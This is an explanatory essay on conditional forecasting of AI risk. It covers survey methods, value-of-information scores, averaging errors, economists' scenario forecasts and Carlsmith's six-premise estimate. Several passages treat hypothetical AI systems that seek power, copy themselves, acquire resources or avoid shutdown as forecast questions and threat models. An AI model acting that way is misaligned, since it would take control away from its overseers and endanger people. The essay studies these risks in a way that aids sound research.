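Her average entropy after she learns whether progress was rapid is 0.25 × 0.469 + 0.75 × 0.211, or 0.275 bits, so the VOI is 0.011 bits. She would become less certain if she learned that progress was rapid, but more certain in the likelier case that it was not, and the average over both cases can never be higher than her current entropy.

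Raw VOI is hard to compare across forecasters because a question's VOI can't exceed the forecaster's current entropy. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0.1% probability, for example, has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each forecaster's VOI by her current entropy. In the running example, the VOI is 0.011 bits and the entropy is 0.286 bits, which gives about 4%.

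An event that doubles the risk can therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place. A much rarer event that raises the risk far more can score about the same. An event with a 1% chance of occurring that would raise the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.50 would also score about 4%. If its chance were only 0.1%, it would score 0.4%.

### Which questions would change forecasters' minds

The table shows the average score for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

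| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to reduce the risk | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, their money, housing or the internet by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
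| A developer has to shut down a costly AI by 2050 because it sought power | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Spending on AI is high by 2070 but signs of safety are poor | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI by 2070 is both capable and aligned with human intentions | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% | Not asked |
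| An AI passes a strict Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with superforecasters than any platform question did. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

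These averages depend heavily on single answers. One superforecaster gave the 2030 warning shot a probability of 0.5% but said it would raise their forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, which is still above the best platform question. Without that answer, the interview questions would still have roughly a sixfold advantage in the published averages.

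The same person had scored that question at 1.8% in the one-minute round two months earlier. All the superforecasters scored the revenue question at zero in that round, but it later ranked second among the 2030 questions. The correlation between people's scores in the two rounds was 0.03 across all the 2030 questions. Twenty minutes of thought may produce better answers than one minute, but a ranking that changes this much needs many more than eight people to support it.

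The comparison also favoured the interview questions. Most of them had already passed a filter designed to find informative questions, while the institute picked the platform questions mainly for their popularity. To isolate the benefit of interviewing experts, the institute would have had to apply the same filter to the more than 200 AI questions it found on platforms.

Experts expected to learn much less about extinction risk by 2030 than later. Their average score was 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). If these expectations are right, events in the next few years will leave most of the experts' uncertainty about extinction unresolved.

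### When averages break the law of total probability

The study includes a diagram of how three events would change the experts' forecasts. For each event, the institute multiplied the whole group's average probability of extinction, 17%, by the average ratio of each expert's conditional forecast to the unconditional one. It didn't average the conditional probabilities directly because different experts answered different questions. The last column below shows what the probability of extinction without the event would have to be for the total to be 17%.

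| Event | Probability | Average ratio | Extinction if it occurs | Extinction if it does not, for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 54% | 1.4 | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 25.5% | 9.8% |

For the power-seeking AI, the study also gives a ratio of 0.6 if the event does not occur, which makes the probability 10.2%. The total is then 0.54 × 23.8% + 0.46 × 10.2%, or 17.5%. Rounding could explain the difference from 17%, so this part of the diagram passes the test.

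The same calculation gives an impossible result for the superforecasters' answers. They gave the 2030 warning shot an average probability of 16% and an average ratio of 13.4. The group gave extinction by any route a probability of 0.25%, and multiplying this by 13.4 gives a probability of about 3.4% if the warning shot occurs. The probability of both events would then be 0.16 × 3.4%, or 0.54%, which is more than twice the total probability of extinction. For the total to be 0.25%, the probability of extinction without a warning shot would have to be negative.

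No individual forecaster had made this mistake, because the survey checked for it and asked people to revise incoherent answers. Averaging created it by combining one forecaster's very high ratio with the others' much higher probability of the event. The forecaster with the ratio of 100 gave the event a 0.5% chance, while the other seven gave it 18% on average and had an average ratio of about 1.

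An analyst can avoid this by averaging the joint probabilities first. The unusual forecaster's probability of both events is 0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%. If the other seven held their average views, each would also give about 0.05%. Dividing the group's average joint probability by its average probability of the warning shot gives about a 0.3% probability of extinction if the warning shot occurs, a tenth of what the recipe gives. The result of this method is always coherent.

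McCaslin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the numbers in the expert diagram don't reproduce their VOI scores. An expert whose probabilities matched the averages for "no aligned AGI" would score about 5% of the maximum, but the experts' own scores averaged 14.7%.

### A full joint distribution from seven superforecasters

The study also produced a complete joint distribution over extinction and four earlier AI-related events, which is a rarer kind of result. The earlier events were the 2030 warning shot, the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens, the deaths of over a million people, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of these events occurring or not. They gave the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred. These answers supply the 31 independent probabilities needed to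 specify the joint distribution. A spreadsheet showed the forecasters the overall probability of extinction that their answers implied.

On average, the seven respondents would multiply their forecast of extinction by 10.7 if all four events occurred and by 0.3 if none did. Their averaged answers imply a 0.94% chance of extinction, nearly four times the figure from the main survey. Two of them had raised their forecasts since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Those changes bring the group's average to at most about 0.8%, so the rest of the difference probably comes from averaging the probabilities of the combinations of events separately from the probabilities of extinction.

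The institute did not ask experts how the earlier events affect one another, because it considered the task too laborious for them. The concerned group's views on this are therefore missing.

### Why the next few years may not settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether forecasters who were concerned about AI risk and those who were sceptical could find questions that would bring their views closer together. It recruited 11 people for each side. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants read, discussed the topic online and joined video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Rosenberg (2025) published the work in the journal *Risk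 Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The final outcome that participants forecast was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

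Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if there were no such finding. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

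The law of total probability helps explain why the figure is so low. A coherent forecaster's current probability is the average of her possible later ones, so she can't expect to move in a particular direction. If the more worried of two forecasters will stay more worried whether or not a crux occurs, they can expect the gap between them to narrow only if they disagree about how likely the crux is. If they agree on that, the gap they should expect afterwards is exactly today's gap.

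Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, rising to 25% if METR reports the dangerous abilities and falling to 15% if it doesn't. This forecaster thinks the report has a 50% chance. A sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, rising to 0.55% with the report and falling to 0.05% without it, and gives the report a 10% chance. The gap between their forecasts is 19.9 points now. It would grow to about 24.5 points with the report and shrink to about 15 without it, so it narrows mainly if the concerned forecaster turns out to have been wrong about the next few years. If the analyst compromises on a 25% chance of the report, the expected gap is 17.3 points.

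But the two groups mostly disagreed about what would happen later. Both put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups also differed on which questions would most change their forecasts. For the concerned group, these were about progress in alignment. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects mattered little to either group.

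Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but nobody can add up their separate effects without knowing how the cruxes are related, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges it didn't measure. If METR finds power-seeking AI, for example, AI can probably also write and deploy other AI systems, so people would learn less from the second discovery if they already knew about the first.

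### Warning signs are not causes

A conditional probability does not have to reflect a cause. An event might raise a forecast of extinction only because it reveals that the world was already more dangerous than it seemed. McCaslin and colleagues accepted events that would be signs of higher risk as well as events that would cause it, and they did not ask the experts which they had in mind.

Experts thought extinction would be 1.5 times as likely if there were no aligned AGI by 2070, while superforecasters thought it would be 0.8 times as likely. The study suggests that superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that no AGI existed. They could still believe that aligning an existing AGI would reduce the risk.

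In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, Will Aldred asked why experts thought a warning shot would nearly double the risk, when it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that few experts had answered the question, and that those who did might not expect this particular kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants had said that a series of incidents causing many deaths or great damage would lower their forecasts, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

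Mistaking a sign for a cause can lead a government to reject a useful law. In the five-event network described earlier, rapid progress makes a licensing law more likely, and the law reduces the chance that AI agents will control power grids. The network gives these probabilities of a large harm.

| | If progress is rapid | If it is not | If a legislature decides as usual | If the law is imposed or blocked at random |
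|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| No law | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The law reduces the risk of harm whether or not progress is rapid. But in the third column harm is slightly more likely with the law than without it, so an official who saw only that column would conclude that the law was useless. This happens because the law and harm are both more likely when progress is rapid. Learning that the law has passed raises the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 40%, while learning that no law has passed lowers it to 18%. In the last column that probability stays at 25% in both rows, and the law cuts the risk by about a fifth.

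Researchers can ask about the last column directly: "Suppose that a lottery in 2031 puts the licensing law into effect. How likely is a large harm by 2035?" The lottery is artificial, but it stops the expert from treating the law as a clue. Comparing her answer with her answer to the ordinary question ("Suppose you learn that the legislature has passed the law") shows how much the clue affects her estimate. Another way is to ask for the risk with and without the law, first assuming that progress is rapid and then assuming that it is not. This works only if progress is the main influence on both the law and the harm.

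Forecasting platforms can't fix the problem by rewording their questions. Metaculus and Manifold both host questions from the study, and the institute also posted conditional pairs on Manifold. In each pair, traders estimate the probability of extinction if an event occurs and if it doesn't. A market on a licensing law would pay out based on what happened after a real legislature decided whether to pass it. Traders who want to make money therefore have to treat the law as evidence about the risk, even if the question is worded to be about the law's effects.

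### Do people update as they said they would?

McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the forecasters again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030, to compare their new forecasts of extinction with their earlier ones. One of the conditions already looks more likely than it did in 2023, when the superforecasters gave a 33% chance that revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030, and the experts gave it 17%. That period has years left, but OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' revenue forecast for the end of 2026 about five months early. If the condition is met, the superforecasters' answers imply that their forecasts of extinction should rise by an average factor of 2.5.

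An expert can be coherent even if her conditional forecast differs from the one she makes after the condition occurs. If she puts the probability of harm at 0.10 if progress is rapid, then raises it to 0.15 once progress has been rapid, she may have learned other things in the meantime. Her conditional forecasts should match her later ones only on average, over many conditions that came true. Other influences can change forecasts substantially. The two superforecasters who changed their minds between surveys both roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction within a year, a bigger change than the group expected from most of the events on its list. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause was the news of those months or the exercise of thinking through the 16 combinations.

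Researchers have begun faster tests with language models, using questions that resolve quickly. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose events that would shift the price of a Polymarket question within 30 days, then measured how far the price moved when each event resolved. Events proposed by the best models moved the price only slightly more than it moved at random moments. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) compared the cruxes that models named in advance with the points on which their repeated forecasts of the same event disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled ones. The models did better when they identified cruxes after writing a forecast, though they still missed many. People may be better than models at identifying their own cruxes, and a survey could check by having experts write out their full reasoning before they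 name the events that would change it.

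## What do economists forecast under different AI scenarios?

The extinction surveys conditioned on single events, such as a warning shot by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) instead asked about the US economy under three broad scenarios of AI progress. This approach, called scenario-conditional elicitation, separates how fast experts think AI will advance from how they think those advances would affect the economy.

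Sixty-nine economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. It took eight hours on average. The experts may not be typical, because only about 3% of the people invited took part.

The three scenarios for the end of 2030 come from LEAP's first wave. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. All three describe what AI can do, whether or not businesses use it.

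Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. This wording avoids LEAP's confusion between vote shares and probabilities. They then forecast each economic outcome both unconditionally and under each scenario. For growth, labour force participation and a few other outcomes, they gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional forecast and for rapid progress, but only medians for slow and moderate progress. The survey also asked short-term questions that could serve as seed questions, such as the unemployment rate in March 2026.

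### Growth and work under rapid progress

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first unconditional and then under rapid progress. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

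| Group | Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%, 3.3% | 2.5%, 3.5% | 61.0%, 59.1% | 58.3%, 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, 3.7% | 3.0%, 5.3% | 61.1%, 60.0% | 60.0%, 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 3.7% | 2.5%, 4.0% | 62.0%, 59.0% | 58.2%, 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4%, 3.5% | 2.8%, 4.5% | 62.0%, 60.6% | 60.0%, 57.7% |

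The US economy had been growing by 2.4% a year, and labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expect little change in growth, even though they give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. In their written reasons, they most often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

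Even under rapid progress, economists' median growth forecast is below the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973, but they are much less sure of it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, their 80% intervals for 2050 under rapid progress are 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. Forecasters in a later LEAP wave were more optimistic and associated rapid progress with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies, according to the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

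Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 under rapid progress. The median economist expects the labor force participation rate, which was 62% in February 2026, to fall by 7 points under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people, comes to about 11 million, which Karger and colleagues round down.

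This calculation treats AI as the only difference between the two scenarios. But a condition can also be evidence about other things, as with the licensing law in the previous section, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that worlds with rapid progress probably differ in other ways. "Lost jobs" is also imprecise, because some people might stop working by choice, and the same economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress.

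### Disagreement about pace and about effects

The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of a group's forecasts into parts with different causes. They illustrate the method with two hypothetical forecasters who predict GDP growth in 2030.

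| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.0%, give or take 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0%, give or take 0.9 | 2.4%, give or take 0.6 |

The "give or take" figures are standard deviations. If an analyst trusts A and B equally, rapid progress has a probability of 25%. Expected growth is then 7.6% if progress is rapid, which is close to A's figure because A thinks rapid progress four times as likely as B does. If progress is not rapid, expected growth is 2.24%. The gap between the scenarios contributes a variance of

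0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39,

which is 89% of the total variance of 6.05. The other 11% is the spread of growth within each scenario. Both parts can be split again into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. The last two columns give the results for the real economists.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, GDP growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
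|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome at a given pace | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome at a given pace | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |

A and B disagree more about pace than about effects, whereas the economists disagree much more about effects. Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts, however, comes from their own uncertainty rather than from either kind of disagreement. Both comparisons support Karger and colleagues' conclusion against Cunningham.

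Part of the reason is that the economists as a group don't expect the pace of AI progress to affect growth much by 2030. The published variances imply they expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. Even if they disagreed about the probability of rapid progress as much as A and B do, that disagreement would explain only about 1% of the variance in their growth forecasts.

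The economists Moll and Imas (2026) and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly disagree about AI's effect on growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas say they believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei, whom they cite, has suggested that AI could bring growth of 10–15%.

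The finding is less secure for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One of the superforecasters, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, explains the problem in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). They expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. Another forecaster who expected AI to stall in 2031 would give very different forecasts for 2050 under the same scenario. The decomposition would count this as disagreement about AI's effects, although the two forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do.

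Bayesian Investor also doubts that capabilities and adoption can be separated over such a long period. Businesses may take decades to adopt a new technology, but sufficiently capable AI could start and run companies that displace the slow adopters.

### Why medians need not average out

The law of total probability also holds for means, but not for medians, so the usual test of coherence doesn't work on them. Forecaster A's overall mean for growth must be

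0.40 × 8.0 + 0.60 × 2.0 = 4.4%.

A's overall median is only about 2.6%. A gives 60% probability to slow or moderate progress, and nearly all of that lies below 4% growth, so more than half of the total probability does too. A could therefore state medians of 8% for rapid progress, 2% for slow or moderate progress and 2.6% overall without contradiction. An analyst who averaged the two conditional medians, weighting each by its scenario's probability, would get 4.4% and wrongly suspect a mistake.

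The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest of the conditional medians, because under every scenario at least half the probability lies at or above the lowest and at least half lies at or below the highest.

The survey's other percentiles allow a stronger test of coherence. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% probability and forecasts median growth of 5% if it happens. She must then give growth above 5% an overall probability of at least 10% (0.20 × 0.50), so her overall 90th percentile can't be below 5%. Karger and colleagues collected the numbers for this test, but their coherence checks used only the medians.

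### Seven checks and a chance to revise

An appendix to the paper lists seven checks.

| Check | Answers that failed |
|---|---|
| 1. Weighted average | The unconditional forecast differed from the weighted average of the conditional ones by more than five times its own size |
| 2. Range | The unconditional forecast lay outside the range of the conditional ones |
| 3. Order | The forecasts did not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress |
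| 4. Direction | Faster progress had the opposite effect to the one that more than 85% of the sample expected |
| 5. Years | Faster progress had opposite effects in 2030 and 2050 |
| 6. Size | The forecast was extreme, such as GDP growth above 30% a year |
| 7. Total | Unemployment and three groups of jobs added up to more than 100% of the labour force |

The first check assumes that each person's mean equals her median. This is badly wrong for forecaster A, but the check is so lenient that the error hardly matters. With an unconditional growth forecast of 2.5%, a respondent fails only if the weighted average is above 15% or below −10%. With a participation forecast of 61%, she can't fail, because failing would require a weighted average above 100% or below zero.

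Checks 3 to 6 flag unusual opinions and typing errors, and someone with coherent forecasts can fail any of them. For example, Bayesian Investor's forecast in a LEAP survey of 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050 would fail check 6. Only check 2 identifies a definite contradiction between medians.

The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check, explained the problem and showed them the relevant answers. They encouraged people to correct mistakes but told them they could keep any forecast that reflected their real beliefs. Anyone who spent substantial time on this could receive another $50. This approach leaves corrections to the respondents instead of a formula, and letting them keep an answer reduces the pressure to change it just to satisfy the analyst.

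If someone still failed check 2, the researchers excluded that person's forecasts of that outcome. They did not contact members of the public, so those respondents had no chance to revise their forecasts.

| Group | Completed the survey | In the growth results | In the participation results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
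| Public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

The exclusions remove 7% of economists and 35% of the public from the growth results, and 13% of economists and 44% of the public from the participation results. The share of experts who failed a check at first was probably higher, since these figures leave out anyone who corrected their answers. Karger and colleagues don't report the initial failure rates for each check.

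The revisions and exclusions had little effect on the main results. Economists' median growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and their 2050 forecast stayed at 3.5%. Across all groups, no median in the results table moved by more than 0.5 percentage points for growth or 1.1 points for participation. This stability is reassuring about the medians, but a group's median can stay the same even if many of its members contradict themselves.

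Weighting the economists changed the forecasts more than filtering them did. The sample was younger and more European than the list of people invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. Without these weights, the median participation forecast for 2050 under rapid progress would be 58% instead of 55%, and the growth forecast would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%.

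### Distributions that nobody stated

The variance decomposition needs a mean and a variance for slow or moderate progress, but respondents gave only medians for those scenarios. Karger and colleagues therefore inferred them. They fitted one curve to each person's unconditional percentiles and another to her percentiles under rapid progress, then worked out what was left over. If p is her probability of rapid progress, the mean for the other two scenarios combined is

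(overall mean − p × mean if rapid) / (1 − p),

and a similar formula gives the variance. This assumes that her answers are consistent, so it can't show whether they are, except when the result is impossible. For between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, the variance came out negative, and the researchers dropped those forecasts from the decomposition.

The researchers note that a badly fitting curve can produce a negative variance, as can incoherent beliefs. For example, Forecaster A's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth are about 1.4%, 2.6% and 8.6%, with a long gap between the two scenarios. The researchers used normal curves for growth, and the one closest to these percentiles by least squares has a mean of 4.2% and a standard deviation of 2.8. Subtracting the rapid scenario then leaves a variance of about −3.5, so this method would exclude A even though A's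 beliefs are coherent by construction.

This error is most likely to affect people who think the pace of AI matters a great deal, because their overall distributions have two peaks. Excluding them makes the pace of AI look less important to the group, which favours the paper's conclusion. The effect may be small, since few economists expect gaps as wide as A's, but rerunning the decomposition with two-peaked curves would show its size.

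### Anchors and bundled capabilities

Before giving their scenario probabilities, respondents read the results of an earlier panel. On average, its experts expected 29.8% of panelists to choose slow progress, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. The economists' average probability for moderate progress, 47.4%, is almost identical to the panel's figure. That may be a coincidence, and the economists did not simply copy the numbers, since their 14.0% for rapid progress is well below the panel's figure.

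But the panel's figures were expected vote shares, which are a poor starting point for probabilities. The survey could have measured the figures' influence only by hiding them from a random part of the sample. Karger and colleagues also suggest that the survey's prominent charts of past data may have kept the economic forecasts too close to historical trends.

Later answers suggest that the scenario probabilities are less stable than the conditional forecasts. In February 2026, the median LEAP economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in this survey, but expected growth of 3.0% by 2030 if it occurred, compared with 3.3%. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Asking for the two separately lets an analyst update the probabilities and keep the conditional forecasts.

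The scenarios also combine five capabilities that may not advance together: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. With three levels for each, there are 243 possible combinations, and the survey describes three of them. By 2030, for example, the world could have the software of the rapid scenario and the robots of the slow one. The survey asked separately how likely a capable household robot is by 2030, but not how that probability depends on progress in software.

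This matters for the finding about disagreement. Suppose two economists agree that participation in 2050 would be 50% if AI could do both office work and physical work by 2030, and 58% if it could do only office work. When asked about rapid progress, one accepts the robots in the description and answers 50%. The other thinks the robots are unrealistic, ignores them and answers 58%. The decomposition would count this as a disagreement about the effects of AI, even though the two agree about those effects.

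Karger and colleagues think such cases had limited influence, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. That would reduce false disagreement, but it would also mean that some of the forecasts for rapid progress assume weaker robots than the question specified.

The survey also doesn't show how growth and participation are related within a scenario. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress had a median participation forecast of 46.6% for 2050, compared with 58% for the others. As with Anna and Ben, this correlation across economists doesn't show whether any one of them would expect fewer people to be working after learning that growth had reached 5%.

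## What happens when a risk estimate multiplies several judgements?

The economists' survey attached a single condition to each forecast, but many estimates of catastrophic risk from AI use a chain of conditions. The forecaster splits the path to disaster into steps, gives each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. The result depends on how the steps are related, even if nobody asks about that directly. The estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more if the forecaster overlooks those relationships, or if an analyst loses them when averaging across several forecasters.

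These estimates rest on the chain rule. For four events, it is

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × P(D|A and B and C).

Each factor assumes that all the earlier events have happened. Using unconditional probabilities instead can make the total far too small.

In the earlier example of AI running most software projects, designing most chips and running most laboratory experiments, each development had a probability of 0.50. This rose to 0.80 if one of the others occurred. If both did, it rose to 0.875 under maximum entropy. The probability of all three is then 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.875, or 0.35, whereas multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.125.

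### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. Carlsmith estimates the probability that by 2070 such systems will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

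| Premise | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
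| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. Raising the first five premises by at most 11 percentage points each, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, is enough to double the estimate. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

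His reasons show that he was trying to condition each step on the earlier ones. He argues that trillion-dollar failures become much more likely once premises 2 and 3 hold, because people are then probably building dangerous systems that some of them will want to deploy. His 65% for premise 4 makes sense only as a probability conditional on those premises. The probability that the first four premises all hold is 13.5%, so quoting 65% as his forecast of such damage would exaggerate it almost fivefold.

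### Do long chains make risks look too small?

Forecasters may not fully take earlier premises into account, even when a column is labelled "if all earlier premises hold". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this problem and two related ones the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his example, the statistician Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver split the path into six stages, which at 50% each would leave a chance below 2%. But a candidate who has survived several stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the later stages should be higher. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, instead of the view he would hold after watching Trump win the earlier ones.

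Correct conditional probabilities can also look overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination in late March 2016. That might have reflected an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. A cautious forecaster might have hesitated to write 90%, and such caution compounds over a long chain. Lowering each of six steps from 90% to 80% cuts the final estimate from 53% to 26%.

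The other problem is that a disaster may happen in several ways. Multiplying the judgements covers only the cases in which every listed step happens, so the estimate leaves out any disaster that skips a step.

The chain rule still holds despite these problems. Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's estimates of whether cryonics would work, and Kaufman replied in *The multiple stage fallacy* that his probabilities were already conditional. Carlsmith accepts that all three problems could affect his estimate, but points out that a shorter argument may just hide the steps, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise.

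He also tried a version with three premises. He gave 65% to such systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the 5.1% from his six premises. This agreement is weak evidence, as he admits, because he already had the six-premise figures in mind. The two estimates are also slightly incoherent, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the three-premise estimate should be at least 5.1%. Raising its last figure from 20% to 23% would fix this, so rounding may be the only cause.

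### Averaging before or after multiplying

An analyst who combines several people's chains can make the same mistake even if each person conditioned correctly. Suppose a disaster requires six steps. Half the experts give each step a probability of 0.9 if the earlier ones have happened, and the other half give 0.1.

If the analyst first averages the experts' answers to each step, every step gets 0.5, and the product of the six steps is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If she first multiplies each expert's own answers, the result is 53.1% for half of the experts and 0.0001% for the other half. The average of these is 26.6%, which is 17 times the first estimate.

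The difference comes from covariance, which measures whether people who give high answers to one question also give high answers to another. For two steps,

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance.

Every expert is either 0.4 above the average on both steps or 0.4 below it on both, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The average product for two steps is the product of the averages, 0.25, plus 0.16, or 0.41. With six steps, the gap between the average product and the product of the averages is larger.

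The chain rule explains why 26.6% is the right answer for someone who starts out trusting the two groups equally. If the first step happens, that is evidence for the group that expected it and raises that group's weight from 50% to 90%. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

| Step | Average answer | Weight on the 0.9 group if all earlier steps have happened | Pooled probability of the step |
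|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | Over 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.50 | Over 99.9% | 0.90 |
| Product | 1.6% | | 26.6% |

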